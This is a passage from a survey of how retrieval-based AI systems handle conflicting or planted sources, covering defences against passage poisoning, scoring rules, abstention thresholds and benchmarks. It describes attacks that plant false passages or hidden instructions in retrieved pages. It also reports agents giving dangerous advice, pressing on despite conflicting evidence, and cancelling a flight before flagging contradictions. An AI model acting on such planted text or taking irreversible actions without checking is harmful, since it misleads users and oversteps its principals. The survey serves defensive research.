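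Without an attack, RobustRAG correctly answered 71% of a set of questions about current events, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. For 38% of the questions, Xiang and colleagues could prove that the answer would stay correct even if an attacker knew the whole defence, a guarantee that an ordinary system lacks. Most of their experiments allow one bad passage in ten.

The guarantee depends on that number, which the system can't determine from the passages. Xiang and colleagues note that the task makes sense only if useful good passages outnumber bad ones. A good passage is useful only if it contains the answer, so if only three of ten passages do, three false ones can match them. The guarantee is also based on the number of passages, regardless of their origin, so an honest mistake in a press release that six sites reprint has the same effect as an attack with six passages.

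*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares several defences when one passage in ten supports a planted wrong answer. AstuteRAG and TrustRAG draw on what the model remembers as well as the retrieved passages. RAGSentinel, the paper's own system, discards passages that differ from the majority. These are the results with Llama 3.1 8B. In the attack columns, the first figure is the share of answers that were correct and the second is the share that matched the planted answer.

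| | Natural Questions, no attack (%) | Natural Questions, attack (%) | HotpotQA, no attack (%) | HotpotQA, attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 78 | 56 / 38 | 76 | 43 / 51 |
| RobustRAG | 67 | 68 / 6 | 55 | 64 / 23 |
| AstuteRAG | 80 | 71 / 14 | 71 | 69 / 19 |
| TrustRAG | 81 | 80 / 9 | 71 | 67 / 19 |
| RAGSentinel | 71 | 68 / 3 | 61 | 60 / 6 |

RAGSentinel let through the fewest planted answers, but TrustRAG gave more correct answers. RobustRAG lost 21 points on HotpotQA even without an attack, probably because those questions require combining facts from several passages and RobustRAG processes each passage separately. Each test used only 100 questions, so small differences mean little.

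RAGSentinel runs a separate small model on the question alone and then on the question with each passage. It records how each passage changes that model's internal numbers, subtracts the average change, and drops the passages furthest from the centre of the rest. Quan and colleagues prove that this removes every bad passage if fewer than half are bad and the bad ones lie far enough from the good ones in those numbers. In practice, planted answers began to outnumber correct ones when only four passages in ten were bad.

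They describe the method as picking up a trace that false claims leave, but it measures distance from the majority. If nine pages gave an outdated figure and one gave the current figure, the method would probably drop the current one. *PRA-RAG* (2026), another recent method, has a proven limit on how far bad passages can shift the combined result. It also requires a minimum accuracy, so a system can't succeed by refusing to answer.

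### Rewarding informative agreement

These defences assume that sources don't change in response to how a system selects them, but people who write web pages can adapt to the selection method. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) proposes a scoring rule meant to make honesty the best way to get a page into an AI-written summary.

To score a source, the system drafts a summary from the other sources and splits it into separate claims, so the source being scored doesn't affect which claims are used. A model then labels each source as supporting, contradicting or not addressing each claim. The system compares the scored source with each other source by taking how often their labels match on the same claim and subtracting how often they match on different claims. The score is the average of these differences, and the system leaves out any source that scores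 below a threshold.

The subtraction removes agreement that is unrelated to the claims. Two pages that contradict every claim agree with each other on each one, but they also match across different claims, so they score 1 − 1 = 0. A page gets a positive score only if its position on a claim helps predict another page's position on the same claim.

If every source takes a position on every claim, the expected score for a pair is

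2π(1 − π) × η₁ × η₂

where π is the share of claims that are true. A source's η is the probability that it supports a true claim minus the probability that it supports a false one. A source that reports the opposite of what it found on some claims lowers its own η, and with it its score.

Jiang and colleagues prove that, with enough claims, no strategy gives a source a better expected payoff than checking the facts and reporting them honestly. Strategies that ignore the evidence do strictly worse. They assume that the claims are independent, that sources' errors are independent given the truth, and that the other sources are informative on average. They also assume that appearing in the summary is worth more to a source than the effort of checking.

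It may take many claims for an honest source to pass the threshold reliably. In the main experiments, honest sources scored about 0.1 on average and the threshold was 0.06. With that gap of 0.04, the proven bound guarantees that an honest source passes 95% of the time once there are about 8,400 claims. This is a worst-case bound, and far fewer claims may be enough in practice.

Copying breaks the rule more directly. In the earlier example, A and B agree on 58% of yes-or-no claims and would match on 50% of unrelated ones, so the pair scores the difference, 0.08. The copies, B and C, always agree, so they score 0.5. Averaging each source's scores with the other two gives 0.08 for A and 0.29 for each copy. Jiang and colleagues recommend removing near-duplicates first. This works for a reprinted press release, but a filter strict enough to remove reworded copies might also remove independent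 pages that confirm the same fact.

In the main experiments, a model wrote seven pages for each question. Four were faithful, one was correct but very short, one was deceptive, and one was false and contained planted instructions. The percentages below are correct answers:

| | Summary of all sources (%) | Keep claims with majority support (%) | Scoring rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 25.1 | 38.6 | 72.3 |
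| ClashEval | 15.6 | 38.4 | 77.1 |

The gains are large, but all five correct pages were rewrites of one reference passage, and the rule favors copies. The experiment shows that the system can find the largest consistent group when that group is right.

Another test added four pages that contradicted every claim. A scoring rule based on majority agreement gave those pages the highest scores, and only 9.5% of the final answers were correct. The new rule scored them near zero, and 74.2% were correct. The subtraction cancels this kind of coordination, but four pages telling the same detailed false story would score well with one another, because they would support some claims and contradict others.

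Jiang and colleagues also tested the rule on 43 questions with real web pages, planting instructions in one inaccurate page per question. The rule raised accuracy from 46.3% to 65.9%. Pages with planted instructions scored clearly lower than the rest, but deceptive pages averaged 0.047, barely below the 0.049 for the lowest-scoring group of truthful pages.

### When false sources can imitate honest ones

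Agreement among sources can't always show which claim is true. Suppose five pages report that a bridge is closed, five report that it is open, and either group could be coordinated fakes. If fakes can match honest pages in number, style, consistency and past record, the same ten pages could appear whether the bridge is open or closed. A method that uses only the pages has to treat both cases alike, so any single answer it picks is wrong in one of them. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the chances of being right in the two cases add up to at most 1.

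The defences above avoid this by assuming that most sources are honest, or at least informative. That assumption comes from outside the pages, which can't show which group is honest. Jiang and colleagues accept that this applies to their own method. If ten sources assert A, one asserts B, and there is no other evidence, agreement gives no reason to prefer B.

Agreement between sources is still useful despite this argument, because imitation takes effort. In Dong and colleagues' simulations, one group of falsifiers could change one answer with four sources but needed more than 700 to change five. Another group, whose copying was harder to detect, changed 50 answers with no more than 100 sources. Some falsifiers also need to change only one answer, such as someone who wants lorries to avoid a particular bridge.

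To do better, a system needs evidence that an attacker can't produce by writing more pages, such as verified facts. In the copying example, the formula gives B a reliability of 1.0, so one proven mistake refutes that estimate, and five checked answers would reveal a mistake 92% of the time. Li and colleagues report that even a few known answers improve truth discovery, either by guiding reliability estimates or by providing a better starting point than equal weights. Checks work best when sources can't predict them, because a strategic source can answer the checkable questions correctly and still lie about the one that matters.

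A direct measurement doesn't depend on how many sources agree. If a working sensor shows that a barrier is up, a thousand pages reporting a closure don't change the reading. To change it, an attacker would have to tamper with the sensor or the connection that delivers its data.

Knowing where reports came from helps software avoid counting one source several times. If it can trace ten articles to one press release, it can treat them as one report. If it can confirm that a notice came from the council, it can give the notice the council's reliability, and attackers can't outvote it with notices from made-up councils. Jiang and colleagues' method similarly lets the operator set reputation weights before scoring. The origin has to be hard to fake. Xiang and colleagues do not rely on search rankings or timestamps because attackers can manipulate both.

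Telling the model where a text came from may help little. In an AstuteRAG experiment that Huang reviews, source labels raised accuracy by 2.1 points on one set of questions and lowered it by 0.7 points on another. Using software to group the copies before the model reads them is safer.

For settled facts, a system can also check retrieved pages against the model's own memory, as AstuteRAG and TrustRAG do. This check fails when the same model wrote the false pages, since its memory probably contains the same mistake.

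## Choosing an answer, reporting the conflict or abstaining

A system that has grouped the copies and weighed the remaining reports may still estimate only a 0.72 probability that the bridge is closed. It then has to choose between telling the driver "closed", reporting that the sources disagree, and looking for more evidence. That choice depends on both the probability and how much harm a wrong answer would do.

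### The decision rule

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one −4, and a report of the conflict 0. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected value of

p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4

This is above 0 only if p is above 0.8. At 0.72, answering "closed" has an expected value of −0.4, so the system should report the conflict. If a wrong answer costs k points, the threshold is k/(1 + k):

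| Cost of a wrong answer | Threshold | What to do at 0.72 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | Answer "closed" |
| 2 | 0.67 | Answer "closed" |
| 4 | 0.80 | Report the conflict |
| 19 | 0.95 | Report the conflict |

One error can also do more harm than the other. A driver who is wrongly told "closed" takes a longer road, but one who is wrongly told "open" may have to reverse a lorry off the approach. The system could therefore reasonably require a confidence of 0.5 to answer "closed" and 0.95 to answer "open".

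A report can also be worth more or less than 0. If it is worth s points, the threshold becomes (k + s)/(1 + k). For a driver who can ring the council in a minute, a report might be worth 0.5, which raises the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9. For an agent that dispatches lorries overnight, with nobody awake to read a report, it might be worth −1. That lowers the threshold to 0.6, so a probability of 0.72 is enough to treat the bridge as closed.

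The 0.72 came from invented reliabilities, but changing them affects the probability more than the decision. If every source instead has a reliability of 0.7, the probability of "open" is 0.70, and if every source has a reliability of 0.5, it is 0.50. Neither answer reaches 0.8 under any of these assumptions, so the system should report the conflict in all three cases. At a threshold of 0.6, the system would answer "closed" with the original reliabilities, answer "open" with 0.7, and report the conflict with 0.5. When the evidence is this evenly split, not knowing the sources' reliability does the most harm if the system's threshold for answering is low.

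*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating the threshold in the prompt. The instructions tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds t, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. Setting t to 0.8 gives the penalty of 4 used above. Without a stated threshold, no single model can suit every user unless it is always right.

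A model needs training to respond to a confidence threshold in its prompt. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), methods that reward right answers and penalise wrong ones usually build in a single, fixed level of risk tolerance. An earlier attempt to train models on thresholds in the prompt did not make them behave differently at different thresholds. The 2026 paper introduces a method intended to make a model adjust when it answers to suit the threshold, without an external rule to interpret its confidence.

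### When a further check is worth its cost

A check has value only if its result could change what the system does. Suppose the assistant can consult a fourth source before it replies, and that source's errors are independent of the other sources' errors. If the fourth source reports a closure, the assistant may become confident enough to answer. The value below is the expected gain from checking first instead of reporting the conflict immediately, using the original payoffs.

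| Reliability of the fourth source | Probability of "closed" if it reports a closure | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.79 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.86 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For the source with a reliability of 0.9, the calculation is 0.72 × 0.9 − 4 × 0.28 × 0.1. If this source instead reports that the bridge is open, the probability that it is open is only 0.78, so the assistant still reports the conflict.

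If a minute's delay lowers the score by 0.05 points, the assistant should consult any of these sources except the weakest. Consulting the weakest source alone wouldn't help even if there were no delay, because its agreement would still leave the probability just below 0.8. Two sources this weak would be worth 0.08 points together if their errors were independent. A source that copies the route planner would be worth nothing, however often it is right.

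### Systems that carry out the choice

None of the three systems below calculates a threshold. They ask language models to compare the texts and decide what to report.

Astute RAG, mentioned earlier as a defence against planted passages, checks web pages against the model's own memory. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the usual name for answering from retrieved documents.) Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Astute RAG*, describe these steps:

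1. The model writes a passage from memory that answers the question, or states that it doesn't know.
2. The software adds this passage to ten passages from the web and labels each one as memory or external.
3. The model groups the passages that agree, separates those that conflict and drops irrelevant ones. It records the origin and number of every passage it keeps.
4. The model proposes an answer for each group, gives it a confidence score and selects one.

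One question was who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*. The passage the model wrote and one web passage wrongly named Zachary Levi, while four web passages named Jason Lee. The model assigned 95% confidence to Lee and 25% to Levi, and chose Lee.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 61.7% of 1,042 questions correctly with Astute RAG, 55.5% with ordinary retrieval and 54.5% from memory alone. Memory and retrieval conflicted on 19.2% of the questions. Memory was right in 47.4% of those conflicts, so always choosing the same source would have given the right answer about half the time, compared with about 80% for Astute RAG.

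With 1 point for a right answer and −4 for a wrong one, a system that is right 80% of the time averages 0.8 − 4 × 0.2 = 0 points, the same as a system that reported every one of these conflicts. Astute RAG could do better by answering only when it is confident, but its last step always selects an answer. Its confidence scores also may not work as probabilities. A judge model approved 95% of them, but it checked whether each score fitted the supporting text, not whether answers were right as often as their scores implied.

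In these steps, the model judges credibility from the text, the number of passages that agree and the two labels, without data on how often a website is right. As noted earlier, the labels make little difference to accuracy. *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports a test on 100 questions with natural conflicts between web pages. Astute RAG scored 50%, ordinary retrieval scored 48%, and the paper's own method, which spreads trust between related documents, scored 59%. With only 100 questions, the two-point gap between Astute RAG and ordinary retrieval could easily be chance.

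MADAM-RAG gives each document to a separate copy of the model, so that a claim found in only one document doesn't get lost among the others. Each copy, or agent, answers from its own document and explains why. An aggregator, another call to the same model, reads all the replies, lists the answers it considers correct and gives its reasons. The agents then see this summary and may revise their answers. This repeats until no agent changes its answer, or for at most three rounds. With five or six documents, that can take about 20 model calls instead of one.

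*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAMDocs, a dataset of 500 ambiguous questions with an average of 2.2 valid answers each. One to three documents support each valid answer. The researchers added up to two documents in which they had replaced the right answer with a wrong one, and up to two irrelevant documents. A response counts as correct only if it includes every valid answer and no false one.

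| Correct on RAMDocs (%) | Ordinary retrieval | Astute RAG | MADAM-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.6 | 31.8 | 34.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 20.6 | 20.8 | 26.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.0 | 13.0 | 28.0 |

MADAM-RAG scored highest with every model but still got about two thirds or more of the questions wrong. On FaithEval, where each question has a single right answer, allowing up to three rounds instead of one raised Llama's score by 5.3 points, to 43.1%. Another test gave each of two valid answers one supporting document and added up to three false documents. The scores of ordinary retrieval and Astute RAG both dropped by 46%. MADAM-RAG's score also fell, but it stayed above theirs regardless of how many false documents were added.

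The debate works well for ambiguity. With the two Jordans from earlier, the agents can establish that 1963 is the basketball player's birth year and 1956 the professor's. It is less clear how they could show that a third document is wrong if it gives 1998 for the basketball player. The prompts include no information about the documents' reliability, and the worked example in the aggregator's prompt treats 1963 as correct without explaining why. A model can get this case right from memory, but if the documents disagreed about an obscure local councillor, the agents would have little to argue about except wording.

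RAMDocs also requires the system to leave out false answers, so a response that listed 1998 as a disputed claim would probably fail. *X-MADAM-RAG* (2026) builds a Chinese and English version with 300 examples, in which a system may describe the conflict instead. This version has not yet had a full human audit.

ConflictRAG uses a different procedure for each type of conflict, much as the five-type taxonomy described earlier recommends. It retrieves five documents and checks all ten pairs for conflicts. A small classifier handles 73% of the pairs and passes the uncertain ones to a language model, which cuts the cost by 62% but lowers accuracy from 95.1% to 90.8%. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictRAG*, then prescribe the following:

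| Conflict | Procedure | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Score each document for authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency, then rank the documents | The scores reflect accuracy |
| Temporal | Prefer the newest document and mention the change | The newest document is right |
| Opinion | Present every viewpoint with its source | Every viewpoint deserves a place |
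| Documents against memory | Prefer the documents | Documents are right more often than memory |

For factual conflicts, a language model scores the documents on each criterion, and a formula gives more weight to criteria whose scores vary more between documents. This variation is not evidence that a criterion is useful, because authority scores assigned at random would also vary a lot and could receive a large weight. The scores do contain some information, however. On 200 factual conflicts, the ranking chose the source that people had identified as correct 82.7% of the time, compared with 78.3% when a model chose directly and 53.4% for a random choice.

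On a test set with planted conflicts, ConflictRAG answered correctly 71.4% of the time, compared with 65.3% for a single prompt that asked the model to identify and resolve the conflicts and 53.4% for ordinary retrieval. Its separate procedures for different types of conflict do help, since accuracy fell by 7.9 percentage points when it treated every conflict as factual. But its classifier identified the type correctly only 74.3% of the time. On factual conflicts, the final answer was right 73.8% of the time. If a right answer scores 1 and a plain report of the conflict scores 0, ConflictRAG would beat the plain report on these conflicts only if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about 2.8.

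### Noticing a conflict and acting on it

A model can notice a conflict and still give advice that ignores it. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, using six scripted conversations on subjects such as health, finance and software security. In one, the user asks about the risks of cryptocurrency, then whether it is a safe core holding for retirement. In the third message, the user points out that the sources seem contradictory and asks the model to resolve this. In the last, the user asks whether to liquidate their retirement accounts and put everything into cryptocurrency.

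At each turn, the software retrieved five documents and kept them in the context for the rest of the conversation. The researchers had added a false assurance, such as an invented expert consensus that there were no risks, to the start of 30% of the documents. They varied the turns at which these documents could appear and tried four additional instructions in the last two turns. In each cell below, the first figure is how often the model acknowledged the contradiction in its third reply, and the second is how often a judge model rated its final recommendation dangerous.

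| Additional instruction | Qwen 2.5 7B (%) | Mistral 7B (%) | Llama 3 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.9 / 67.1 | 12.0 / 18.1 | 23.6 / 39.4 |
| Evaluate the evidence critically | 75.9 / 56.9 | 20.8 / 19.4 | 35.6 / 51.9 |
| Express uncertainty if the evidence conflicts | 86.6 / 35.2 | 70.4 / 17.1 | 92.1 / 47.2 |
| Prefer the most recently retrieved documents | 90.7 / 64.4 | 59.7 / 16.2 | 64.4 / 55.1 |
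| Identify and assess conflicts before answering | 99.1 / 50.0 | 96.8 / 56.5 | 88.0 / 46.8 |

Every instruction made all three models acknowledge the contradiction more often, but none made all three safer. Asking Qwen to express uncertainty nearly halved its dangerous recommendations, while every instruction made Llama less safe.

The measurements are rough. Human reviewers rated 15% of a sample of responses dangerous, compared with 41% for the judge model, which often counted a discussion of risks as an endorsement. Mistral's jump to 56.5% disappeared when people did the rating. The acknowledgement score was based on keyword matches, and "however" accounted for 41% to 68% of them. By the third message, the user had pointed out the contradiction, so a model could mention it without having detected it independently.

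The central finding is better supported. When people applied the labels, four models gave dangerous advice about equally often whether or not they had acknowledged the contradiction, with differences of no more than 2.2 points. With these labels, the instruction to express uncertainty also reduced Qwen's dangerous responses, from 15% to 8%.

Yu and colleagues also report that larger models make dangerous recommendations more often. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the rate rose from 55% at 1.5 billion parameters to 94% at 32 billion. Part of the final increase may come from a change of judge. The 32-billion model was scored by a different judge, which rated 55% of the human-reviewed sample dangerous, compared with 41% for the judge used on the smaller models. All these models are fairly old, and the study limited their replies to 120 tokens, which leaves little room for caveats.

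*AgentAbstain* tests newer models in tasks where they can take actions. Each of its 263 tasks comes in two versions that differ in one detail, so that the agent should act in one and stop in the other. In one task with conflicting evidence, the user asks the agent to confirm that a policy document is the approved 2024 version and then write a briefing on it. The file's record gives 2024, but the registry gives 2025. The agent should tell the user about the mismatch instead of writing the briefing.

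Each task in the conflicting-evidence category has two versions, one with a conflict and one without, and an agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0, and one that chooses at random would average at most 25%. This was the hardest of the eight categories. The 17 models averaged 28%, and the best, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 40%. The agents usually completed the version without a conflict, so the low scores are mostly due to agents not stopping when the evidence conflicted. The category has only 30 to 39 pairs of tasks, and newer models have come out since.

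In the three categories where the reason to stop emerges during the task, 74% of the agents that wrongly continued had already received that reason in a tool result. Similarly, in the tool experiments described earlier, models often worked out that a result was wrong but rarely warned the user.

An agent can also report a conflict too late. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before they pointed out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Developers could reduce this risk with software that blocks irreversible actions until the agent has compared the relevant sources, but this only helps if the comparison reveals the contradiction.

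### Grading the answer

A benchmark that checks only the final answer gives no credit for reporting a conflict. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a response commits to disputed claims. A model splits the response into claims and labels whether each document supports, contradicts or is irrelevant to each claim. The paper computes two scores from these labels, and lower is better for both. The first is the share of claims with at least one supporting and one contradicting document. The second is the share of relevant documents that contradict a claim, averaged over all claims.

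In the bridge example, one source supports the answer "The bridge is closed" and two contradict it, so the answer scores 1 on the first measure and 0.67 on the second. The answer "The council has announced a closure, but the route planner and the company list the bridge as open" should score 0, because every source supports part of it and partial support counts as support.

The result changes if the model splits that sentence into separate claims. The grader may then treat "the council has announced a closure" as contradicted by the route planner, even though the planner's result contradicts only the closure, not the announcement. Liu and colleagues suspect that this happened in their tests, where models wrote 100 reports on contested subjects. Asking for cautious wording lowered Qwen3 32B's share of disputed claims from 53.9% to 52.0%, but more detailed instructions, which included attributing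 information to sources, raised it to 55.8%. A metric with this flaw would discourage attribution, the wording that most clearly separates reports from facts.

The scores can still help a model correct itself. On TruthfulQA's questions about popular misconceptions, feeding the detected conflicts back to Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite raised its accuracy from 84.9% to 89.0%. Asking the model to consider the evidence carefully, without giving it the scores, raised accuracy to 86.8%. In one case, the feedback led the model to abandon its correct answer that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it, because several authoritative-looking pages claimed otherwise. The method treats all documents as equally reliable, so it could not help the model discount those pages.

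Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, require an answer to name which source supports which position. Their grader reads the question, the retrieved documents and the answer with its citations, then makes up to six checks:

1. The main claim cites a relevant document.
2. At least two cited sources support it.
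3. Those sources have independent origins.
4. The answer acknowledges any conflict among the sources.
5. If there is a conflict, the answer attributes each position to its source. If there is none, the answer does not overstate or understate the consensus.
6. In a conflict, the answer weighs the sources' authority, recency and internal consistency.

The grade is the number of the first failed check, or 7 if the answer passes them all. The researchers graded 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant, all of which had passed a correctness test. Only a third passed every check. Another third cited pages that did not provide independent support, and 12.5% overlooked a conflict.

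A *reward model* scores a model's answers during training. Zhao and colleagues trained one with 4 billion parameters, which graded 83.9% of their 1,160 test cases correctly, up from 38.3% before training. They then used it to train an 8-billion-parameter model that writes answers from retrieved documents. The average grade that a separate judge gave this model's answers rose from 2.83 to 4.19.

That training did not reward factual correctness, and a well-sourced false answer can earn a 7. The grades also favour claims with several sources. An answer that relied on the council's notice alone would fail the second check, even if only the council decided when the bridge closes. When all the support comes from one origin, an honest answer can't score above 3, so training could teach a model to present copies as independent. Zhao and colleagues track this risk in their evaluation. Each document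 comes with an authority level for the last check, so the grader doesn't have to judge the reliability of an unknown source.

### False balance or hidden doubt

Reporting every disagreement would burden readers. Liu and colleagues cite a finding that retrieval returns contradictory evidence for a quarter of unambiguous open-domain questions. At that rate, a person who asks 20 questions a day would see about five warnings and would probably soon stop reading them.

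A neutral report can also mislead. If the assistant writes "one source lists the bridge as closed and two list it as open", many drivers will believe the majority, although the reliabilities in the example favour "closed". The same wording could make a conspiracy website seem as credible as a health agency. Reporting a real qualification is different. When Liu and colleagues asked the search service Perplexity whether everyone should get vaccinated, its answer strongly recommended vaccination for everyone and left out the medical exceptions in its own sources. Mentioning severe allergies would have made the answer more accurate without presenting vaccination as an open dispute.

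A system that chooses an answer without reporting the conflict presents its doubtful answers the same way as its certain ones. Astute RAG was wrong in about one conflict in five, and a reader who saw only the final answers couldn't tell which ones to check. Developers who look only at accuracy also have little reason to report conflicts. Removing the conflict notes from ConflictRAG's answers lowered correctness by only 1.3 points, while its transparency rating fell from 4.35 to 1.42 out of 5.

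Much of the disagreement disappears if the system can give the likelier answer and name the dissenting source. Suppose we deduct 0.05 points for the attention the extra sentence takes, and reduce the penalty for a wrong answer from 4 points to 2 because some readers will check. The expected value is then p − 2(1 − p) − 0.05, where p is the probability that the answer is correct. This beats a neutral report when p is above about 0.68 and a bare answer when p is below 0.975. If p is 0.72, the assistant could write: "The bridge is probably closed. The council has announced a closure, although the route planner and the company's own notes show it as open."

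The system should say "probably" only if it has some basis for it. If it knows nothing about the sources' reliability, it should leave the word out and give details that help the reader judge, such as who published each report and when. For example, a driver who uses the same route planner every day may know that it often misses closures. If the sources are two unfamiliar websites, the reader may be no more able to judge than the system, and suggesting where to check would be more useful than describing the dispute.

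The upper limit of 0.975 also offers some protection against planted disagreement. Suppose the assistant is 99% sure that the bridge is open, and someone publishes a false closure notice on an unknown site with an assumed reliability of 0.55. The probability falls to 0.988, still above the limit, so the assistant can leave the notice out. Ten such pages from the same person, counted as independent, would lower it to 0.93, and the assistant would start warning drivers about the invented dispute.
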